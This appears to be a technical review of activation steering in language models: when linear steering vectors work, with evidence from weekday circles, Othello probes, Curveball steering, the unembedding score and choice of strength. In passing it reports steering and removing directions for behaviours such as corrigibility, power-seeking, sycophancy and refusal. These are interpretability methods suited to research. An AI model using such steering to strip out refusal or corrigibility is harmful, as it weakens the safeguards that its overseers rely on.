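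Engels and colleagues suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, but steering the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model can therefore represent the day on a circle and still have an ordinary direction for the time of day.

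Their test of context is the most relevant to steering vectors. They took tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in the name of a day and made versions ending in each of the other six. Changing the earlier text mostly shifted all seven days together and kept their arrangement. Once the researchers subtracted this common shift, the scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. So although weekdays need two dimensions, and the offset from Monday to Tuesday differs from the offset from Tuesday to Wednesday, each offset should be much the same in most contexts.

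### Why results vary by example

Gao and colleagues argue that steering results can vary from prompt to prompt even if every concept has a fixed direction. Under their Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis, the variation comes from the sideways part of the steering vector, where overlapping concepts mix. They tested this with 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. In the results they present for Gemma, shrinking the sideways part meant the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. The sideways part therefore both helps to bring out the concept and damages the text.

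The hypothesis also predicts that two prompts can need similar changes in activation and still respond differently to the same vector. For each pair of prompts, the team compared how similar the needed changes were with how much the prompts differed in the vector strength at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, effectively zero. The team takes this as support for its view that the sideways part makes single prompts unpredictable. A simpler possible explanation is that the model was already closer to mentioning the concept on some prompts and so needed a smaller push.

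Overlap can't be the full explanation for anti-steerable examples. If everything after the addition were linear, a fixed vector would change the score of a given answer by the same amount on every prompt, however much the concepts overlapped. For the same change to help on some prompts and hurt on others, the later layers must respond to it differently. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this with an approximation for small steering strengths:

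output with steering ≈ output without steering + α J(x) v,

where α is the strength, v is the steering vector and J(x) is a matrix of how sensitive the output is to each entry of the activation on prompt x. The vector is the same for every prompt, but J(x) isn't. Suppose J(x)v raises the logit difference by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another. Steering then backfires on the second prompt even if the concept has a perfectly consistent direction at the layer where one adds v. At larger strengths the approximation itself fails, and doubling α may no longer double the effect.

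### Concepts that become linear when redescribed

The Othello model shows how convincing a false case of nonlinearity can be. The original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), found that nonlinear probes recovered the board much better than linear ones. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg report that nonlinear probes for black and white stones reached 98.7% accuracy. Linear probes reached 62–75%, not much better than the 61.8% from always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game.

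The gap disappears when the label changes. Let s be +1 for a black stone and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A stone belongs to the player about to move when s × t = +1, and the model represents this product as a direction. Since t × t = 1, the colour is

s = (s × t) × t.

To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply two quantities, which a small neural network can do but a linear probe can't. Linear probes do so well with the labels "mine" and "yours" because these labels remove the need to multiply. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones.

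The wrong label would also have ruined a steering vector. If black and white take equal numbers of turns, the direction for "black" points one way on half of the turns and the opposite way on the other half, so the difference of means is close to zero. With the right label, Nanda and colleagues could change how the model represented a stone by adding a vector. They counted errors in the legal moves the model predicted for the altered board. Addition left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the original study's nonlinear method and 2.72 with no intervention.

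So a nonlinear method can succeed on a concept that has a good linear direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* treats a concept as nonlinearly encoded when a small neural network can read it from the activations but a linear readout can't. The board met that criterion under the original labels for the stones, but a linear readout worked once the stones were relabelled.

Sometimes the label is fine, but the activation also contains information the label doesn't cover. An activation for "Athens" includes the word's spelling and grammar as well as its meaning, so an offset between two words can include differences in all three. In an invented example, the first two entries represent meaning and the third represents spelling, with Greece at (1, 0, 0), Athens at (1, 2, 3), China at (3, 0, 0) and Beijing at (3, 2, −3). Athens − Greece + China is (3, 2, 3), which is 2 away from Athens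 but 6 away from Beijing. If we drop the third entry, the result matches Beijing exactly.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, did something similar in Llama 2 7B. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Earlier work had found that some heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its exact tokens. The team combined the weights of 80 meaning-copying heads into one matrix and multiplied the activations by it. This raised accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing from 47% to 80%.

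The matrix discards information but is a linear map, so the structure it revealed was already linear. About 256 of its 4,096 dimensions were enough. A matrix made from the token-copying heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". The test allowed only words from the same task as answers, which is easier than searching a full vocabulary. But the candidates included the input words, and wrong answers were often input words. Opposites still failed, as the symmetry argument predicts, and so did many relations with several words on one side.

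Feucht and colleagues tested words, not behaviours. The gain might be smaller for behaviours, because a steering vector already removes some irrelevant information by averaging over many examples. Irrelevant information affects directional agreement more, because this measure uses each difference separately, and the irrelevant information makes the differences look less parallel. Some behaviours with low agreement may therefore have a consistent direction within a smaller part of the activation.

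### Other reasons steering can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the concept and set of examples. The same is true of a claim that a concept is nonlinear. Researchers would have to rule out several other explanations before concluding from a failed steering vector that a behaviour is nonlinear.

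| Other explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The layer or strength is unsuitable | Search both again for this behaviour and model |
| The vector is noisy or contains another difference between the groups | Add examples and vary their wording and topics |
| A different direction would work | Try several linear methods on new questions |
| A bias towards certain answer tokens hides the effect | Swap the answer letters |
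| The label covers several behaviours | Split the dataset and build a vector for each part |
| The label leaves out part of the context | Redefine it, as with "mine" and "yours" |
| Later layers respond differently to the same change | Compare small steps at several layers |
| The model doesn't represent the behaviour | Try to produce it with a prompt |

Tan's team did part of the first check by repeating the layer search on their worst datasets, but this didn't help. They did not split the datasets or redefine the behaviours, so the labels could still have caused the failures.

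A poorly chosen direction can be hard to recognise because it may separate the examples well and still steer badly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares 14 directions in each of six cases, with a linear probe's direction at one end of the range. The probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means and steered weakly. A simple linear formula predicted how the steering effect would vary across the 14 directions, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, so the probe's weak steering can be explained without curvature. The formula uses each direction's cosine with the difference of means and how strongly it can be applied before side effects reach a fixed limit.

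### Whether nonlinear methods rescue the failures

If linear steering fails on some behaviours because of nonlinearity, nonlinear methods should help most on those behaviours. Nonlinear methods that mainly improve behaviours where linear steering already works well may just be stronger overall.

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained small changes to a model's attention weights, so that the effect on the activations depends on the context. On AxBench, the method achieved a combined score of 1.62 with Llama 3.2 3B, against 0.97 for prompting, the best reference method, and 1.59 against 1.53 with Qwen3 4B. Because the comparison was with prompting, these scores don't show whether the method works better than a fixed steering vector. MetaSteer also learned from a large set of preferred and rejected responses, which could explain its advantage just as well as its dependence on context.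 Its effect matched the ordinary steering vector more closely for some concepts than for others, but Jafari and colleagues caution that a poor match doesn't rule out some other fixed direction.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) made the more direct comparison. Its method maps each activation into a space that also represents products of the activation's entries, such as x², xy and y² for an activation (x, y). A curve in the original space can become straight in the new one. The method adds the difference between the two groups' averages in the new space and then maps the result back, so the same step changes each activation differently.

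They first tested Curveball on artificial data, with two groups of points on a sphere of adjustable curvature. Linear steering and Curveball did about equally well when the curvature was below 2. Above about 8, linear steering pushed the points far off the sphere and Curveball did not. This confirms that curvature can make linear steering fail. But they raised the curvature by shrinking the sphere, and part of the difference arose because a step of the same size overshoots further on a smaller sphere.

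The next table shows their results on real behaviours. For the first four, the figures are the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the matching answer on two-choice questions. For the last four, they are the increase in a trait score from 0 to 100 that a language model gave to free text. Each group starts with the behaviour that linear steering changed most in Llama.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Phi 3.5 mini, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, Curveball |
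|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. In Llama, it mostly improved behaviours that linear steering could already change. Sadness, the free-text trait on which linear steering was weakest, gained only four points, while humour and rudeness got much worse.

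Raval and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence that activations are curved, and both have problems. One is the ratio of the distance between two activations along a learned surface to the straight-line distance between them, which should be 1 in a flat space. But they measured the straight-line distance in a neural network's compressed code and the distance along the surface after decoding, so a decoder that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 even in a flat space.

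The other evidence comes from corrigibility in Llama, where steering vectors built separately for each cluster of activations pointed well away from the overall vector. The direction therefore seems to depend on context, yet corrigibility is the only two-choice behaviour in Llama on which linear steering beat Curveball. Clustering alone can also produce some of this variation. For example, if one cluster of opposite answers lies to the left of the average and the matching answers don't share that shift, the cluster's steering vector will point further to the right.

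The Phi results look more like a case of Curveball working where linear steering fails. Linear steering raised the four two-choice behaviours by less than 3 points each, while Curveball raised corrigibility by 93.4 and self-awareness by 25.4. But linear steering raised the free-text traits in Phi by 61 to 90 points, and all four two-choice behaviours responded to it in Llama, corrigibility most of all. Its uniform failure on these behaviours in Phi is more likely to mean that the layer or range of strengths suited Curveball but not linear steering on these questions, though Phi may instead represent the behaviours along curves that Llama lacks. The team steered Phi only at layer 22, so the first step would be to repeat the linear test at other layers and over a wider range of strengths.

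## Directions that can be read but do not change behaviour

Raval and colleagues steered Phi at a single layer, so linear steering may have failed only because they chose the wrong one. Word analogies can't fail for this reason, because no layers follow the addition. In a language model, the later layers have to respond to the added vector, and sometimes they don't. Adding a direction for a behaviour can then leave the behaviour unchanged, even if a probe reads that direction easily.

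### Three senses of linear representation

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three claims that people make when they call a concept linear:

- Subspace: examples that differ only in the concept differ by parallel vectors, as when "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the model's activations.
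- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

Word-analogy research tested the first claim. Steering depends on the third claim, but directional agreement is evidence about the first and separability is evidence about the second. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe can show that a model has formed a representation, but only an intervention can show that later layers use it.

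At the last layer, the first claim leads directly to the second. With f(x) for the final activation and g(y) for the unembedding vector of a word,

log [ p(queen | x) / p(king | x) ] = f(x) · ( g(queen) − g(king) ).

If this difference is parallel to one vector u for every male-female pair, then the log-odds for each pair equal f(x) · u times a positive constant specific to that pair, so u is a linear probe for gender.

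The third claim requires more, because adding a vector used to read one concept may change several. Suppose the probe for gender is u = (1, 1) and the probe for capital letters is z = (0, 1). Adding u to an activation changes the gender reading by u · u = 2 and the capitals reading by u · z = 1. Adding v = (1, 0) instead changes the gender reading by 1 and leaves the capitals reading unchanged, so v is the better vector to add if only gender should change, even though u is the best vector for reading gender.

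To get from u to v, Park, Choe and Veitch change what counts as a right angle by replacing the ordinary dot product u · z with u · Mz, which they call a causal inner product. M is a symmetric matrix chosen to make the result zero for any two concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and capitals. Because M is symmetric, u · Mz equals Mu · z, so adding Mu leaves unchanged every concept z that can vary independently of u. Mu is therefore the steering vector. In the example, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) turns u into (1, 0).

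Finding M directly would require knowing the directions of thousands of concepts. The three researchers instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is unrelated to that of another. For example, knowing that a word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, one valid choice of M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors.

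They tested this on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. The vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king". They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the new inner product. But Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that random vectors in many dimensions are too, so the steering tests are better evidence.

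The proof covers only the last layer because it starts from the formula for f(x) · g(y). An activation at layer 13 affects the output only through the non-linear layers above it, so no such formula applies. Park, Choe and Veitch leave middle layers to future work. As Lee and colleagues point out, most experiments find that linear probes and steering vectors work best in middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

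Correct log-odds don't guarantee the intended output, even at the last layer. After "He is my", a gender vector should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, found that adding a probe's direction often raises the probability of unrelated words instead. When they steered Gemma 3 4B from base verbs to third-person forms, "to" gained probability as the output shifted from "maintain" to "maintains".

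They call this a type mismatch, because a probe is a rule for reading activations, not a displacement of them. Their alternative moves the activation in small steps, recalculating the direction at each step from the words that are currently likely, and it disturbs unrelated words less. Ordinary addition also disturbed unrelated words less when they used the difference between average activations, which may be one reason the difference of means often steers better than a probe.

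### Cosine similarity depends on coordinates

Part of the problem is that model outputs don't determine the angles between vectors. For example, the offsets (1, 1) and (1, −1) between final activations are at right angles. If we double the first entry of every final activation and halve the first entry of every unembedding vector, their dot products stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the offsets become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6.

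Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use this kind of argument to classify common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. (A group action is a mathematical description of such a set of changes.) Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosine similarity, but stretching a single axis does not. Stretching also changes offsets and probes in opposite ways. If the first axis is stretched by a factor of two, an offset of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a probe of (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8, although the probe's reading for the offset is unchanged.

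Skip-gram has the same freedom in its choice of coordinates, because its training depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Two offsets that are exactly parallel stay parallel under any such change of coordinates. If they are only roughly parallel, with a cosine of 0.3 for example, the change could raise or lower their cosine.

How freely vectors can be rescaled without changing a model's output depends on where in the model they are measured. Attention in a transformer compares query vectors with key vectors, and one can stretch the queries in almost any way without affecting the output, as long as the keys shrink to compensate. This doesn't change the activations that researchers usually steer, so cosines measured there remain valid under it. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained model are facts about that model, but a broader claim would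 need the same angles to appear in separate training runs. It is therefore reasonable to rank behaviours by directional agreement within one layer, but much riskier to compare the agreement of behaviours in Llama 2 with that of word relations in word2vec.

### The unembedding score

If readability isn't enough, we need another measure to identify the directions that later layers will use. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), Jayadev Billa proposes the unembedding score. Billa applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the activation at some layer, as if that layer were the last, and measures the share of prompts for which the correct next word ranks first. The score uses a technique known as the logit lens and requires no training.

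Billa first compared layers within five broad families of prompts, covering arithmetic, geography, sequences, changes to words and analogies. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the score was zero up to layer 15 in every family and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. To measure steering, Billa took the average activation on prompts with a chosen answer, subtracted the average on the other prompts, and added the difference to the activations on those other prompts. Across layers, the score correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with the increase in the chosen answer's probability. Part of this correlation arises because both rise with depth. After controlling for depth, the pooled correlation was 0.51.

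In four of the five families, steering at the highest-scoring layer had almost the largest possible effect. For geography, the highest-scoring layer was the final one, where steering had 0.1% of its effect at the best layer. Leaving out the final layer fixed this.

Predicting which concepts can be steered at all was harder. Across families that differed in format, the correlation between the highest score and the steering effect was 0.18, not statistically significant. These families varied in the number of possible answers and in how many prompts had the chosen answer, from 74 for the digit 9 in arithmetic to three for "dark" in the analogies. An average over three prompts is very noisy, so poor vectors may explain some of the failure.

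Billa then built 25 controlled families. Each had two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, with about 88 prompts per answer and the same kind of template throughout. Across the 24 usable families, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero and had almost no steering effect. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models but only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B.

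The table shows six of the controlled families in Gemma. The last column gives the target word's rank among about 256,000 tokens when Billa applied the unembedding directly to the steering vector.

| Answers | Unembedding score | Increase in target's probability | Vector length | Rank of target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia | 0.41 | 19.8 points | 112.5 | 3 |
| Metal, wood | 0.38 | 16.7 points | 132.8 | 1 |
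| Solid, liquid | 0.21 | 14.6 points | 117.2 | 1 |
| Mammal, bird | 0.42 | 13.2 points | 57.8 | 8 |
| Even, odd | 0.27 | 0.6 points | 13.9 | 15,198 |
| Natural, artificial | 0.00 | 0.0 points | 2.4 | 220,916 |

Continents fit the prediction well, and in Llama 3.1 8B steering raised the target's probability by 77 points. Billa also cites parity (even or odd), with a score of 0.02, as a case where a low score correctly predicts failure. In Gemma, however, parity scored 0.27, higher than solid or liquid, and still barely responded to steering. The last column explains this better than the score does, because it shows that the parity vector doesn't point towards the word "odd".

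The vectors also differ greatly in length, and the experiment did not adjust for this. The vector for continents was about eight times as long as the one for parity and almost 50 times as long as the one for natural versus artificial. Across the ten concepts for which Billa lists vector lengths, length has a rank correlation of about 0.68 with the steering effect, compared with about 0.55 for the unembedding score. Ten concepts are too few to show which predictor is better, and a long vector may be a sign that the model separates the answers clearly. But the experiment should be repeated with vectors of equal length before anyone treats the score as the main cause.

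### Three regimes

To find out whether a model holds information that the unembedding misses, Billa also trained a small neural network at each layer to adjust the activation before the unembedding. Together, the two measurements give three regimes:

- If even the network can't recover the answer, the model doesn't yet represent the concept at that layer, and no steering method should work there.
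- If the network can recover the answer but the unembedding alone can't, the concept is present in a form that doesn't line up with the output. Difference-of-means steering should fail, though other methods might work.
- If the unembedding alone can recover the answer, difference-of-means steering should work.

In the second regime, directions can be read but do not change behaviour. At layer 15 of Gemma, the network recovered more than half of the answers for sequences, geography and arithmetic, while the unembedding recovered none. For changes to words and analogies, the network recovered more than half only at layers 19 and 20, when the unembedding was already recovering some answers, so these two families are weak examples of this regime. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, had almost no effect on any of the five families. Billa separately steered prompts about London towards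 Paris. Steering at layer 22 made Gemma place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", but at layer 13 the vector had no effect.

Some of the missing information in the second regime was encoded linearly, but in a different direction from the one the unembedding uses. A linear correction to the activation, trained separately for each layer, raised the score for geography at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70. Billa describes concepts in this regime as nonlinearly encoded, which goes further than the evidence.

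Billa reports that a linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. This is weaker evidence than it looks if the probe's task was to pick out prompts with the chosen answer. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had that answer, so always guessing "other" would be right 98% of the time. The small network's results are more convincing because it had to find the correct token in the whole vocabulary.

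### Why alignment with the output should matter

Each layer of a transformer adds its own output to the activation it receives, so a vector added at one layer is still part of the sum at the end. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final scores of a steered model as

scores = U · norm( h + αv + R(α) ),

where h is the final activation without steering, α is the strength, v is the steering vector, U is the unembedding and "norm" is the final normalisation step. R(α) is everything the later layers do differently because of the vector.

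The vector can therefore affect the output in two ways. The direct effect comes from αv itself, and its size for a given word depends on the dot product of v with that word's unembedding vector. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Asia" and (−1, 0) for "Europe". Ignoring normalisation, adding (1, 0) raises the log-odds of "Asia" against "Europe" by 2, while adding (0, 3) has no direct effect on them, even though it is three times as long. If Asian and European prompts differ only in the second entry at that layer, a probe can tell them apart perfectly, but adding the difference of their means will not directly change these log-odds.

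The indirect route goes through R(α). A vector that doesn't point towards any useful word may still cause later layers to write one that does. If the vector is added late in the model, few layers remain, so the direct route should matter most and the unembedding score should predict well. If it is added in the middle, the indirect route can matter much more.

This would explain why the score works for Billa's factual concepts, which can be steered only at late layers, and why it may not work for behaviours, which other studies have steered at middle layers. Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2 at layer 13 of 32. Lee and colleagues' survey describes a study of six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, in which steering worked best at layer 15 of 28.

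Multiple-choice steering gives a clearer reason for doubt. When the answer letters are randomised, a vector that directly made one letter more likely would help on only half of the questions. Some steering vectors work on nearly all the questions, so they must act indirectly. The unembedding score would probably miss such vectors, although nobody seems to have computed it for these datasets.

Billa does include refusal, in a 16-layer model where steering worked from the middle layer onwards. But that test measured how well the refusal direction separated the prompts, not the unembedding score. The result agrees with the results on separability but gives little evidence about whether alignment with the output matters for behaviours.

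### Behaviours spread over many tokens

Sycophancy can take a whole paragraph to express, unlike the name of a continent, which is one word. Billa suggests three ways to extend the score to longer outputs like this, but none has been tested systematically.

The first option is to use only the first token of the reply. This might work for refusal, which has standard openings, but not for sycophancy, which can begin with either "yes" or "no".

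Another option is to add up the probabilities of all tokens that fit the concept, such as "therefore" and "moreover" for a formal tone. The last option is to compute the score at each step of the reply and combine the results, but this requires a correct token at each step, which most behaviours don't have.

Another problem with sets of words is that a score based on them could measure whether a steering vector changes the topic instead of the behaviour. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that at very large strengths the output depends only on the steering vector after normalisation and unembedding, not on the prompt. The most likely words at a strength of 200 are therefore close to a direct reading of the vector. For "joy" they included "happiness" and "laughter". For "sycophancy" they included "brilliant", "admiring" and "impeccable", which fits the suspicion that sycophancy vectors partly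 add praise. For "lying" they included "thieves" and "truth", which one might use to discuss lying, but a model can lie without using any of these words.

Fan and colleagues predict whether steering will succeed from activations instead of the unembedding. They let the steered model generate a few tokens, run the unsteered model on the same text, and compare the two sets of activations at several tokens and layers. A classifier then predicts whether the full response will show too little of the concept, succeed, or become incoherent. With difference-of-means vectors, the classifier scored about 0.80 out of 1 for concepts in its training data and 0.72 for new concepts, on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally.

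This method can detect the indirect route that the unembedding score misses, because it measures how the vector's effects spread through later layers. It also works on ordinary replies of any length. But it needs a large set of labelled attempts for training, and it predicts only the outcome of one attempt at one strength. It doesn't explain why a behaviour is hard to steer, and a researcher has to build the vector and start steering before it can predict anything.

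### Choosing the strength

Steering too weakly leaves the behaviour unchanged, and steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose and then fell as steering strength increased, but the range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts. For some concepts the range was wide, while for others a small increase in strength took the model from no effect to incoherent text.

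Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a similar pattern in a simplified model and checked it on eleven language models. As the push gets stronger, the probability of most words related to the target rises, peaks and falls, and eventually a few words dominate. For small pushes, the damage to the model's general predictions grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength does about four times the damage.

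A direction can therefore seem to be missing when it was only tested at the wrong strength. Suppose one behaviour responds to multipliers between 2 and 4, and another to multipliers between 10 and 14. A researcher who tests both at 3 will conclude that only the first has a direction. At 12, only the second will seem to have one, because steering towards the first will produce incoherent text. The same mistake can happen when comparing methods or models. Probe vectors in Qwen and Gemma needed multipliers about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did, and more than 20 times as large as probe vectors in Llama did.

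Activation vectors grow longer as they pass through the model. Yao and colleagues note that Contrastive Activation Addition puts the vectors for different behaviours on a common scale, but not those for different layers. The same multiplier can therefore change the activations a lot at one layer and only a little at another, so a search over layers at one fixed strength may choose the wrong layer.

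Testing a range of strengths at each layer helps tell these failures apart. If the behaviour changes as intended at some strength, the direction works and the original setting was wrong. If the output goes straight from unchanged to incoherent as strength increases, at every layer, the vector is probably wrong, or the model has no single direction for the behaviour.

Another check is to remove the direction instead of adding it. Yao and colleagues describe a study of refusal, by Arditi and colleagues, that both added and removed the same vector. Removal deletes whatever part of each activation lies along the direction, so the vector's length doesn't matter and there is no multiplier to choose. If removing the direction weakens the behaviour but adding it has no effect, the model does use the direction, and the addition probably failed because of its strength or layer.
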